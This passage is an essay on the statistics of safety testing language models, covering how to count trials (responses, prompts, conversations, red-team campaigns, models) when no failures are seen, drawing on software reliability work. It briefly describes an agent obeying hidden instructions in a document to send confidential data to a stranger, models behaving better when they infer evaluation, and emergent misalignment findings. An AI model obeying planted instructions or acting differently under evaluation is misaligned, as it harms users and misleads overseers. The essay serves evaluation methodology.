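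For a given prompt, all m responses pass with probability (1 − p_i)^m. Before the draw, the chance that a cluster is clean is therefore the population average of this quantity, E[(1 − p_i)^m]. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power m can't make it larger, so (1 − p_i)^m is at most 1 − p_i for every prompt. Averaging both sides gives

E[(1 − p_i)^m] ≤ 1 − p

The draws are independent, so the chance that all G clusters are clean is at most (1 − p)^G. This is the success-run formula with clusters as the trials. If p were above 1 − 0.05^(1/G), a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. That value is therefore a valid 95% upper limit on p.

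Six clean prompts with ten responses each give a limit of 39.3%. Counting all 60 responses would give 4.9%.

The proof also works without assuming that responses to the same prompt are independent. A cluster can be clean only if its first response passes, and the first response to a randomly drawn prompt passes with probability 1 − p. The chance of a clean cluster is therefore at most 1 − p, however the other nine responses depend on the first. Counting clusters remains safe if the ten responses share a seed or come from a stored answer, but not if something links different clusters, such as low server load throughout the test.

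The limit of 39.3% is correct if each prompt either always fails or never does, because then nine of the ten responses to each prompt add no information. If all prompts have the same failure rate, all 60 responses count as independent trials. In every other case, the chance of seeing no failures lies between these extremes, and it can't be lower than with 60 independent responses because the average of (1 − p_i)^m is never below (1 − p)^m. Counting every response therefore gives a limit that is too low whenever prompts differ.

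With a fixed list of prompts, by contrast, unequal failure rates made the limit safer. A bad prompt on a fixed list is certain to be tested, whereas a random draw can miss it. Suppose that one prompt in ten in a large population fails half of the time, as on the earlier list. A tester who draws six prompts at random and collects ten responses to each will see no failures 53% of the time, mostly because none of the six is a bad one.

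A tester who counts each prompt as one trial needs 59 prompts with no failures to make a 95/95 claim about the population's failure rate, whether each prompt receives one response or a hundred. But extra responses do support a stronger claim about how many prompts fail often. Suppose the tester wants an upper bound on the share of prompts that fail at least 10% of the time. With one response each, a prompt that fails 10% of the time usually passes, so 59 clean prompts show only that this share is below about 50%. With ten responses each, such a prompt fails at least once 65% of the time, and the bound falls to 7.6%.

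### When prompts share a template

Ten paraphrases of one request may all fail for the same reason, and so may ten prompts that differ only in the name filled into a template. If the tester draws templates at random and then writes or generates prompts from each, each template is a cluster. The proof is the same, except that the first response now comes from a random prompt in a randomly drawn template. Ten responses to each of 60 prompts from six templates make 600 responses, but the limit is still 39.3%. The limit applies to the average failure rate across templates, weighted by the chance of drawing each one, so a template that users rarely follow may count as much as a common one.

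Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applies this reasoning to models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. Nadaf counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. This reduces 5,200 judged responses in one set of measurements to 8 units, 2,100 in another to 83, and 670 in a third to 52. Nadaf explains that the error of counting responses separately is easy to miss because it leaves the estimated rate unchanged and only narrows the interval around it. In one comparison, 26.9% of a model's 670 responses were misaligned. Nadaf's interval, based on 52 prompts, runs from 16.7% to 40.2%, while treating the 670 responses as independent would give about 24% to 30%.

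Two of Nadaf's tests produced no misaligned responses, so the success-run formula applies to them, provided that the prompts were random draws. The original model gave no misaligned responses in 400 attempts at 8 questions. The upper limit on its misalignment rate is 0.75% if each response counts as a trial and 31% if each question does. A fine-tuned model gave none in 2,100 attempts at 83 units after an intervention blocked a pattern of internal activity during training. Its upper limit is 0.14% counting responses and 3.5% counting units. Even the 3.5% limit supports the paper's claim that the intervention worked, because 27.7% of responses were misaligned without it.

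Even Nadaf doesn't apply the rule everywhere. One analysis uses 195 probes, which come from only 75 prompts, to test whether an edit to the model reduced harmful behaviour in general more than the ability to portray a bad character. The data showed that any difference was smaller than a limit set in advance when each probe counted as a trial, but not when each prompt did, so Nadaf keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found no difference.

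Counting prompt families rather than prompts as trials can leave very few trials. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model changes during training, uses prompts that share sentence templates. It resamples templates first and then the items within them, but one of its settings has only three template groups and another has four. In a success-run test, three groups without a failure would give an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate, and four would give 53%. Because intervals based on so few groups are unreliable, the paper also reports intervals clustered by item, which are less strict.

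*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons, six for each of 200 sets of background papers. Treating each set as the unit loses little precision. It widens the intervals by 11% to 27%, so the 1,200 comparisons are equivalent to about 740 to 970 independent ones. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

### Resampling whole prompts

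Those repetitions are an example of the bootstrap, a common alternative to Miller's formula. The tester simulates repeating the experiment by drawing from the collected data at random, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculating the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives an interval. Redrawing individual responses makes the interval as misleadingly narrow as one from the pooled standard error, so the tester should redraw whole prompts, each with all its responses.

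Nadaf does this, usually with 10,000 redraws, and Broadwater's error bars came from the same method. The method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) make that assumption explicitly in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* when they estimate how varied a model's outputs are, and they collect several independent responses to each prompt. The documentation for vitals, an evaluation package from the tidyverse family of data-analysis tools, likewise treats the question as the independent unit and repeated runs of a question as repeated measures.

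The bootstrap has the same problem as Miller's formula when no prompt fails. No redraw can contain a failure, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a fix for data in which each person wrote several texts. It adds one imaginary person with one success and one failure. For six prompts with ten responses each and no failures, this would put the 95% upper limit at about 6.5%, far below the 39.3% guaranteed by counting each prompt as one trial. If a fifth of prompts always failed and the rest never did, six randomly drawn prompts would show no failures 26% of the time, and the tester would then report a limit of 6.5% when the true failure rate was 20%.

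Rare failures can make error estimates unstable even when some failures are observed. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models' responses to 20 items under different framings, with 84 responses per item. For harmful responses, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, while resampling whole items gave 0.18. The paper attributes the gap to a small fraction of resamples with almost no variation in harmful responses, which made the estimated errors unstable. It also reports that the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples, and it treats 0.025 as the main result. That choice is generous with only 20 items, because the standard test treats the responses as independent.

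Having few clusters is also a known problem for clustered standard errors. Didenko and colleagues cite econometric work by Cameron and a different Miller, which found that these errors then tend to be too small, and they give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests set at 5% produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The zero-failure limit is still valid with few clusters, but it is too high to be useful.

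### Prompts that nobody drew at random

The weak point of this view is that researchers write most test prompts, or select them because they are difficult, typical or interesting, instead of drawing them at random from a population. Miller assumes a super-population, but a tester who wrote 59 prompts has no sampling probabilities to use in the proof.

The choice of prompts can change the result a great deal. Nadaf recounts that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to 8 selected questions, but in 6% of responses to 48 preregistered questions. A test with no failures on deliberately difficult prompts may be good evidence about ordinary use, because ordinary prompts should fail less often, but the same result on prompts that resemble the model's safety training may be poor evidence. Statistics alone can't justify 95% confidence about ordinary use in either case,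 because the tester has to argue that the chosen prompts are harder or easier than the ones users will send.

According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, the psychologists Raaijmakers and colleagues objected to Clark that researchers don't always select words randomly and independently. They argued that if researchers carefully match the words in two conditions, or give different participants the same words in different conditions, the differences between words largely cancel out and the test for participants is enough. This argument helps when a tester compares two models on the same prompts, but not in a success-run test, which has only one condition and must put an upper limit on the failure rate itself.

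A tester could instead limit the claim to the tested prompts. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni recommends a similar default, assuming that a finding holds only in situations very like those in which researchers observed it. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the Human Sciences*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that even this can be too strong, because a pattern in the data may not hold in the situations that produced it. Likewise, a tester who makes no claim about new prompts still has to collect enough responses to the tested ones.

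*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022), an economics paper by Alberto Abadie and co-authors that Miller cites for his method, offers a better reply. As Didenko and colleagues summarise it, the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments, and correlation within clusters is not a sufficient reason on its own. This settles much of the dispute between counting responses and counting prompts. If the tester fixed the list of prompts and only the responses are random, the responses are the trials and the claim covers that list, even if the responses to each prompt are similar. If the tester drew prompts at random from a log of user requests, the prompts are the trials. If the tester drew templates, or drew users and then took all of each user's requests, the templates or users are the trials.

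But the principle can't turn a hand-written list into a random sample. If one person wrote all 59 prompts, their habits and blind spots affect every prompt. Grouping the prompts by text similarity, or fitting a mixed model that estimates the differences between groups, doesn't solve this, because the data contain no prompts by other writers.

The tester can, however, sample prompts at random. Suppose a company has a pool of 100,000 logged requests. A random number generator picks 59 of them, the model answers each once, and no response breaks the rule. The 95% upper confidence limit on the average failure rate across the pool is then 4.95%. A program that fills in templates at random can also serve as the pool, since it defines which prompts are possible and how likely each one is. The limit then applies to that program's prompts, and the tester still has to argue that they resemble what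 users will send.

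## The view that every whole conversation or test campaign is a trial

People often use language models for conversations and multi-step tasks, rather than for single requests that a tester could draw from a log. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first response, and the model reads both before it writes again. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task on its own by taking actions such as opening files and running commands, starts each step from whatever the earlier steps left behind. Some people therefore count the whole run, from a fresh start to its end, as one trial, which fails if the model breaks the rule at any point. For the same reason, they count a whole test campaign as one trial if the tester uses the result of one attempt to design the next, even if every attempt reaches the model in a fresh context.

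Some failures also exist only at the level of the whole run. An agent that copies a customer database one record at a time may do nothing forbidden in any single step. A similar problem arises in control software, which repeats the same calculation many times a second. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that a controlled machine can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, so engineers have to define system failure over successive repetitions.

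### How software engineers define a run

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for companies that supply software to the European Space Agency, defines a test run as "a period of execution of the software that is a useful unit of testing". Someone must also be able to decide whether the run succeeded or failed. A "test campaign" is any series of runs, such as all the runs in an acceptance test, whether or not the tester adapts.

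Strigini and Littlewood distinguish two ways of producing runs. The tester can restart the software for each run and let it continue until it fails or reaches a natural end, such as the end of a space mission. Or the tester can start the software once, leave it running for a long time, and treat pieces of that execution, such as the responses to individual commands, as runs. They regard restarting as the least problematic method for trustworthy predictions, but say that a long execution is often the only practical way to get realistic inputs and a realistic internal state.

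If the software works for a limited time and its successive operations are strongly correlated, they recommend treating the whole mission as one run, or each phase as a run if the phases are independent. The tester then estimates the probability of failure per mission. In general, they recommend choosing a stretch of execution so that successive stretches would be independent in real operation. That would be one conversation for a chat service that starts every conversation with an empty context, but it may be one user's entire history with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

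Their description of inputs supports the same choice. If a control program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, they treat the 200 values together as one input, a point in a space of 200 dimensions. The series of values is a *trajectory*, a path through the space of possible readings. Likewise, a user's messages in a 20-turn conversation can count as one input to the model, so 59 conversations provide 59 inputs.

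### Why one failure makes another more likely

Strigini and Littlewood give several reasons why a failure in one short run cut from a long execution usually makes a failure in the next run more likely. Two of these reasons apply most directly to language models.

One reason is that inputs change gradually. A boiler's temperature is close to what it was a second ago, so if the program mishandles certain temperatures, it will probably fail several times in a row. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe trajectories that enter a region of inputs where the program fails and stay there. They add that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row.

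Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, tested this on two programs, written by different developers, that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each of 30 known defects, the inputs that caused failures formed connected regions. When he chose new inputs at random for each cycle, the failure-free intervals fitted a constant failure rate. When he changed the inputs in small random steps, as in a real plant, the overall failure rate hardly changed, but the chance of failure fell the longer the program had gone without one.

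A long run without failures can be misleading when each input is close to the last. In a simulation, Bishop gave a program a defect that covered 10% of the input space and let the inputs move by at most 3% of their range per cycle. With independent inputs, the program would run for an average of nine cycles between failures. With small steps, the average was more than 100, and after 100 failure-free cycles the expected number of further ones was more than 1,000. A tester who counted 100 failure-free cycles as 100 independent trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%, although the program fails on 10% of its inputs.

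Conversations also tend to change subject gradually. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers about drug doses. A conversation that drifts onto that subject may produce several bad responses in a row, while one about gardening may never reach it. Twenty safe responses about gardening are mostly evidence that drug doses didn't come up.

The other reason is that a first failure can damage the program's internal state, or reveal that the state was already damaged. In Bishop's experiment with fresh random inputs, the lengths of the failure bursts fitted a constant failure rate for only about half of the faults. He explained the rest by damage to variables that the program kept between cycles. Salako and Zhao credit a 1996 paper by Strigini with the same explanation.

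A language model's parameters don't change during a conversation, but its context does. If the model complies with a harmful request, its answer stays in the context, and the model reads it before writing every later response. An agent's actions can affect later steps in more ways, for example if it has altered a file or found a password. A breach may also be the first visible effect of something earlier, such as hidden instructions in a web page the agent read ten steps before.

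Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, add that dependence can come from how a program resumes after a failure. Bishop warns that restarting a program has little effect if its inputs stay similar. A user who pastes the same request into a new conversation has cleared the context but is still in the same region of inputs. Strigini and Littlewood therefore accept a reset as a clean break only if later inputs are independent of earlier ones. For a conversation, this means an empty context and a newly drawn scenario.

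The evidence comes from small programs, not language models, and Bishop notes that many of his defects were large ones found during development, and so not typical of faults in finished software. We know from how a model works that it reads its own earlier responses, but how strongly they affect later breaches has to be measured. Still, the engineers' results justify putting the burden of proof on anyone who treats turns as independent. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, call independence between successive executions an "often false" assumption that researchers make to keep their mathematics tractable.

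### Counting 59 conversations of 20 turns

Suppose a tester draws 59 scenarios at random, and a simulated user plays out each one in a fresh conversation with 20 responses, or turns, from the model. None of the 1,180 turns breaks the rule. The success-run formula gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 0.25% if each turn is a trial and 4.95% if each conversation is. The meaning of these limits depends on what the tester assumes.

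| Trials counted | 95% upper limit | What the limit applies to | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,180 turns | 0.25% | share of turns that break the rule | every turn |
| 1,180 turns | 0.25% | average chance per turn that a conversation, clean so far, breaks the rule | conversations only |
| 59 conversations | 4.95% | share of conversations with at least one breach | conversations only |
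| 59 conversations | 4.95% | share of turns that break the rule | conversations only |

Counting turns gives no advantage to a tester who wants to make a claim about conversations. If turns were independent and about 0.25% of them broke the rule, the chance of at least one breach in 20 turns would be 4.95%. Counting 59 conversations gives exactly the same limit as counting their 1,180 turns, because 0.05^(1/59) equals 0.05^(20/1180). It also requires no assumption about how the turns within a conversation affect one another.

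The two counts do give different limits on the share of turns that break the rule. Suppose that 2% of conversations break the rule at every turn and the rest are clean. Then 2% of turns break the rule, and a tester who runs 59 conversations will find them all clean 30% of the time. The claim that at most 0.25% of turns break the rule would be wrong by a factor of eight. The limit of 4.95% is safe, because all the conversations have the same length, so the share of turns that break the rule can't exceed the share of conversations with a breach.

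The lower limit is nevertheless valid for a narrower quantity. Let h_t be the chance that a conversation breaks the rule at turn t, given that it was clean until then. The chance that all 20 turns are clean is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_20)

This holds however strongly the turns depend on one another, because each factor already takes the earlier clean turns into account. The product is at most (1 − h̄)^20, where h̄ is the average of the 20 chances, as with a fixed list of prompts that have unequal failure rates. The probability of 59 clean conversations is therefore at most (1 − h̄)^1180, so 0.25% is a valid 95% upper limit on h̄. But h̄ covers only first breaches. A clean test has no turns after a breach, so it gives no evidence about how the model behaves after one.

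Strigini and Littlewood recommend a similar count for software whose failures come in bursts. The tester counts only the first failure of each burst and predicts how often new bursts will begin. This rate is the right one to use if the first failure would end the mission. If every failure does some harm, such as losing a satellite photograph, they say the average rate over all failures matters instead.

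The difference between first failures and all failures also explains an apparent disagreement in the engineering literature. Strigini and Littlewood write that assuming independence between runs in operation makes predictions of survival too pessimistic if the failures actually cluster, while Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence is optimistic. Strigini and Littlewood start from the correct overall failure rate. If 5% of turns break the rule independently, 36% of 20-turn conversations are clean, but if the same breaches all fall within 5% of conversations, 95% are clean. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi use a Markov model, in which each run's outcome depends on the previous one, and start from the chance of failure after a success. If that chance is 1% but the chance after a failure is 50%, the overall rate is almost 2%, nearly twice the 1% that independence would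 suggest. A tester with a clean result is in the position that Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi describe, because every turn in the test followed a clean one or opened a conversation.

Neither limit applies to longer conversations. The limit for 40-turn conversations would be 9.7% if turns were independent, but a model may follow the rule in short conversations and break it only when the context grows longer than any the tester tried. Strigini and Littlewood require runs long enough for such changes in the failure rate to appear.

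### A hundred adaptive attempts as one trial

Red-team testers try to make the model break its rules, and they seldom work through a fixed list of prompts. If the model refuses a direct request, a tester may try a fictional setting, notice that the model hesitates, and spend the next hour on variations of that setting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last has "run one trial, not a hundred". The prompts are not independent, and they do not come from one distribution, because the way the tester chooses them changes during the campaign.

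Clearing the model's context between attempts doesn't remove this dependence, because the tester still remembers what happened. Suppose a tester decides after ten attempts that role-play is the model's weak spot and uses the remaining ninety to test it. If the real weakness is requests in a less common language, those ninety attempts mostly repeat one mistaken guess, much like the cycles of a program whose inputs stay far from a defect.

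If the tester counts a hundred failed attempts as a hundred trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.95%. If the tester counts the whole campaign as one trial, the limit is 95%, which rules out very little. The two figures are consistent, because a campaign of 100 attempts that each have a 2.95% chance of succeeding has a 95% chance of at least one success. The lower figure is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the next attacker, who may spend a hundred attempts on a different idea, will probably fail. Kaur says evaluators are most likely to misapply her framework in their own favour by counting adaptive attempts as separate trials.

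She counts a campaign as a true repeat only if it is run by another operator or with another seed, and nothing carries over from the earlier campaign. A human tester can't forget the previous campaign, so a new person has to take over. An automated attacker, such as another language model that writes the prompts, can start again with a new random seed if it keeps no record of earlier successes and failures. On her reporting form for clean results, evaluators state whether the trial was a prompt, a campaign or a replication, and how many independent trials they ran, counted in that unit.

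With 59 such campaigns and no success, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that at most 4.95% of campaigns of the same kind would succeed. With five campaigns and no success, the limit would be 45%. "The same kind" includes the operators' skill, their budget and the point at which they gave up.

Kaur treats a single campaign as evidence and asks how much its failure should lower the odds that the model is unsafe. That depends on how often the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. By her calculation, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if the unsafe model broke the rule on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones,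 one failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

The argument depends heavily on these percentages, which are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first one, the tester has to run the same campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring the rate also brings back the need for replication. By the success-run formula, a tester needs 29 independent campaigns against the reference, all successful, to show with 95% confidence that a campaign succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the model under test behaves better when it infers that someone is evaluating it, the rate measured on the reference will make a failed campaign seem like stronger evidence than it is.

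### When a tester may split a long run

The obvious objection is that whole runs take a lot of time and labor. If an agent's task takes three hours, 59 tasks take 177 hours, and 59 campaigns of a hundred attempts require 5,900 attempts from operators who haven't worked on the model before. A tester who can complete only a few runs will get a limit too high to be useful.

Strigini and Littlewood themselves raise another risk of having few runs. Some missions may have a high failure rate and others a low one for unknown reasons, so a few long runs may all happen to be of the safer kind. With 1,180 turns available, a tester learns more about the variety of conversations from 59 with 20 turns each than from ten with 118 turns each, which would give a limit of 25.9%. But the ten long conversations could reveal breaches that occur only after turn 20.

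Strigini and Littlewood let the tester divide a mission that is too long to test whole, but only into phases that can be sampled independently and whose results can be combined to predict survival of the whole mission. Suppose an agent's task has four independent phases with failure rates p_1 to p_4, so the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)(1 − p_4). If the tester runs each phase 59 times and sees no failure, the probability of that result is this product raised to the power 59, which gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the failure rate of the whole task.

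This is the same limit that 59 complete tasks would give, so splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of testing. Strigini and Littlewood note that dividing a test into short or long runs makes little difference to the total operating time it requires. But splitting lets the tester run the phases in parallel, and reuse the results for a new task made up of the same phases if their failure rates stay the same.

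Testing the phases of a task separately can miss failures if an earlier phase affects a later one. Suppose an agent first reads a set of documents and then sends emails. In 5% of tasks, a document contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent send confidential data to a stranger. A tester who checks only the reading phase sees nothing wrong, because reading the document breaks no rule. A tester who checks the email phase from a clean start will never see the failure either, so both phases could pass any number of tests even though 5% of whole tasks fail.

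Strigini and Littlewood use a telephone exchange to show what a justified split looks like. Calls are a natural unit but are not independent, because each call changes the exchange's records, an event in one town causes a wave of calls there, and one call often prompts another. Testing the exchange over many separate periods in many places would be very expensive. Testers therefore argue that the details of one call hardly affect the next, that most effects fade quickly enough for calls far apart in time to be practically independent, and that they can test unusual traffic as a separate category. Strigini and Littlewood stress that these are factual assumptions, which people often make without considering them explicitly. Experiments can check some of them, and engineers can check others by inspecting the design, for example by confirming that the exchange completely overwrites a call's data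 when the call ends.

Distance between turns in a conversation doesn't make them independent trials, because the early text stays in the context until the software removes it. The phases of an agent's work are better candidates if the software starts each one with an empty context and a restored copy of the files. If the software instead passes a written summary to the next phase, the later phase can depend on the earlier one through that summary. The tester then has to start the later phase from summaries that real earlier phases produced, including summaries from tasks that contained a hidden instruction.

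Starting every run from an empty state can also make a test unrealistic. An assistant that stores notes about its users may behave well with a new user and badly with one whose notes have accumulated for a year. Strigini and Littlewood describe a way to test such cases without waiting a year, which is to set the program's internal variables to values that earlier use would have left. For the assistant, the tester could draw 59 user accounts at random, load a copy of each account's notes, and run one conversation from each. That would make 59 trials, provided no run can change what another reads.

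## The view that one model is one unit, however much it is tested

The 59 user accounts in the last example, the 59 prompts drawn from a log and the 59 red-team campaigns all involve the same model. People who take the factory comparison literally object that each of these tests included only one unit.

A factory tests some units to learn about others, including units it hasn't made yet. This works because chance affects how each unit is made. Copies of a model don't vary in this way, because each is a file with the same parameters. A fault in one copy is in all of them, and running the model on ten thousand servers still gives the developer only one unit to test. Chance affected the model earlier, in training, when a random number generator set its initial parameters and the order of the training text. To get 59 independent units, the developer would have to train 59 models.

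On this view, responses are repeated measurements of one thing, like Hurlbert's net bags at a single spot in the lake. They can make the measurement very precise. A million independent clean responses would put this model's failure rate at less than about three in a million under the test conditions, but they would still come from one unit.

### What one clean model shows about the next

Suppose a developer trains one model, tests it thoroughly and finds that it passes. Let p now be the share of models from the same training process that would fail the same test. With n = 1, the success-run formula gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05, or 95%, at 95% confidence. Even if 95% of the models from that process would fail, the developer would still get a good one at the first attempt one time in 20, which a 95% confidence level doesn't rule out. One pass gives only 5% confidence that at least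 95% of such models would pass. If two models are tested and both pass, the upper limit falls to 78%. It falls to 45% with five passes out of five, and to 26% with ten out of ten.

Collecting more responses from one model doesn't lower the upper limit on the average failure rate across all the models that the training process could produce. The proof for randomly drawn prompts also works if each cluster is a model and the observations in it are that model's responses, and the limit then depends only on the number of clean models. With one clean model it is 95%, whether the tester collects 59 responses or a million. The worst case behind this figure is a process in which 95% of models break the rule in every response and the rest never do. Nobody believes that a real training process is like this, but that judgment rests on what developers know about training, not on the clean test.

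The 95% limit matters only for claims about the process. A developer who retrains a model every few months by the same recipe needs such a claim to skip the tests, and a regulator needs one to approve a developer's training method once for all future models. A company that makes claims only about the one frozen model it releases does not. Strigini and Littlewood describe the opposite mistake, inferring the quality of one program from the quality of the process that produced it. They write that good development practice shows at best that a company produces reliable software "on average", so anyone who depends on a particular program needs to measure that program.

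### How psychologists count

Psychologists encountered the problem because some of them give language models questionnaires and experiments designed for people. If 1,000 people answer a question, a researcher has 1,000 participants. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, circulated two papers in 2025 on what changes when one model gives all the answers.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 responses at temperature 1 and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants. The confidence intervals are too narrow because the responses share the same parameters and training history. Lin accepts, as do people who count every response, that responses from fresh contexts may be conditionally independent, but draws from one model's distribution are still not separate participants.

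Lin cites an experiment that shows the difference in practice. When many people estimate a quantity, the average is often close to the truth because their errors are independent and partly cancel out. Researchers who simulated a crowd with a language model could not reproduce this effect because the simulated participants' errors were not independent.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or manipulates, so the unit depends on the study's question. It is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt condition in a study of how different prompts affect one model, and the session in a test of how consistently one model answers. If a study includes fewer than about five independent models, Lin advises using the comparison only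 to describe those models. Under Lin's definition, a safety test can have 59 trials for a claim about one frozen model but only one trial for a claim about models in general.

### Software that always fails on the same input

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software decades earlier. They call software failures *systematic*, meaning that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. A language model's responses to the same input vary, so conventional software is harder to treat statistically.

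Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that hardware reliability methods don't suit software, because software doesn't corrode or suffer from fatigue, and its copies don't vary as manufactured parts do. Their answer to a mechanical engineer who asks for the reliability of a software component is that it is either 1 or 0. Standards bodies disagree on this. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a statistical method for software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects the idea that software of a given safety level has a failure rate.

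Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, noted that quality inspectors take complete units off an assembly line, but with software "there is only one unit produced". It is also hard to say what testing that unit would involve, because testing an operating system is not much like running a washing machine through its cycle. Hamlet observed that these two difficulties appear to cancel out. Each test runs the program on one of the many inputs it could receive, so the usual solution is to treat the tests as a sample of inputs instead of units.

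Strigini and Littlewood give the fullest version of this reply. The word "systematic", they explain, describes how a fault turns into a failure, and not the pattern of failures that users see over time. Nobody knows which inputs a program will receive next, or which of the inputs that nobody has tried would make it fail. Chance enters through both, so engineers need probabilities even for a program that contains no randomness. The *operational profile* is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in real use. Let π(x) be the probability of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The program's failure rate is then

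p = Σ_x π(x) × f(x)

A program's probability of failure per use can be any number from 0 to 1, although each input always gives the same result. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, make a related distinction between software that is deterministic and software whose behaviour someone can predict. A common way to picture the probability of failure is an urn of balls that represent possible executions, with one colour for success and another for failure. Each use of the program draws a ball. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, engineers have used statistical methods based on this idea to assess protection software in British nuclear power plants.

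For a language model, f(x) can also lie between 0 and 1, because the model may break the rule in only some of its responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the formula is the same. One model can therefore have different failure rates for different users. Suppose a model always gives dangerous answers to one class of questions about drug interactions and never breaks the rule otherwise. If such questions make up 0.1% of the public's requests and 8% of pharmacists' requests, the failure rate is 0.1% for the public and 8% for pharmacists. Testing 59 requests from the public's log without a failure gives no upper limit on the failure rate for pharmacists.

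This reply changes the population from the programs a developer might make to the inputs one program will receive. The 59 trials then support a claim about future use of that program. The reply doesn't show that the model is more than one unit, and the 95% limit for future models from the same process doesn't change.

Hamlet set out this reply but was not satisfied with it. The tester may not know the operational profile, and a guess can be badly wrong. For instance, random numbers look nothing like the signals a radar program receives, though a tester could record live ones. A large program may also consist of many special cases, so that good behaviour on common inputs predicts nothing about rare ones. Inputs also give a distorted view of the program's parts, because many different inputs may send the same value to a routine deep inside. Hamlet compared this to drawing only silver-coloured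 balls from an urn, then learning that the urn held both brass and steel balls and that they had been drawn with a magnet.

If the tester draws inputs at random from the true profile, the limit holds however the failing inputs are arranged. But the special cases show how little the limit guarantees. A part of the program that handles 1% of requests could fail every time, and 59 random requests would miss it more often than not. In a safety test, that 1% may contain the requests that matter most.

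Hamlet preferred to estimate the probability that no failing input exists. That is unlikely to help with a language model. At temperatures above 0, the software usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, unless a setting cuts off the least likely ones. Almost any rule-breaking response therefore has some chance of appearing, so it is more useful to estimate how large that chance is.

### When a clean record counts as evidence

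Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who hope to use a formula to calculate reliability from operating hours. In one example, a client wants to run safety-critical software on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. At 95% confidence, the formula would put the failure rate below about three per 100 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood support the statistical approach but warn that such a calculation generally won't work, because the operating history rarely meets the formula's conditions. The table applies those conditions to a language model.

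| Condition for counting failure-free runs | What it means for a language model |
|---|---|
| The output depends only on the input | The seed, the context and the state of the server have to count as part of the input |
| Every run starts from a known initial state | An empty context, with files and stored notes restored |
| The probability of failure stays constant | One frozen version, with unchanged settings |
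| The tester detects every failure | A judge that misses no breaches |
| Future inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones | The test requests resemble what users will send after release |
| Nothing unnoticed affects the result | No hidden dependence on, for example, the time of day |

Strigini and Littlewood's account can apply to a language model even though its output varies randomly. They define an input broadly enough to include anything that affects the output, such as the load on the computer. The seed is therefore part of the input, and a tester who gives every response a fresh seed draws that part at random, as happens in real use.

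Hidden influences are harder to exclude. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to keep a program from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

They are strictest about the distribution of inputs, which must be identical to the old one, not merely similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A supplier's records will usually contain no examples of this. A new customer whose inputs match the records, except that they occasionally include that combination, will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

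A small difference between the test and later use matters more when the claim is stronger. Suppose 1% of future requests are of a kind the test never included, and all of them fail. After 59 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 4.95% to about 5.9%, which few people would worry about. But a tester who claims at most one failure in 10,000 after 30,000 clean trials could be wrong by a factor of about 100. New kinds of request are also likely. Strigini and Littlewood note that a new business system prompts its users to do things its designers never envisaged, and some users of a language model deliberately search for inputs that work like the switch to maintenance mode.

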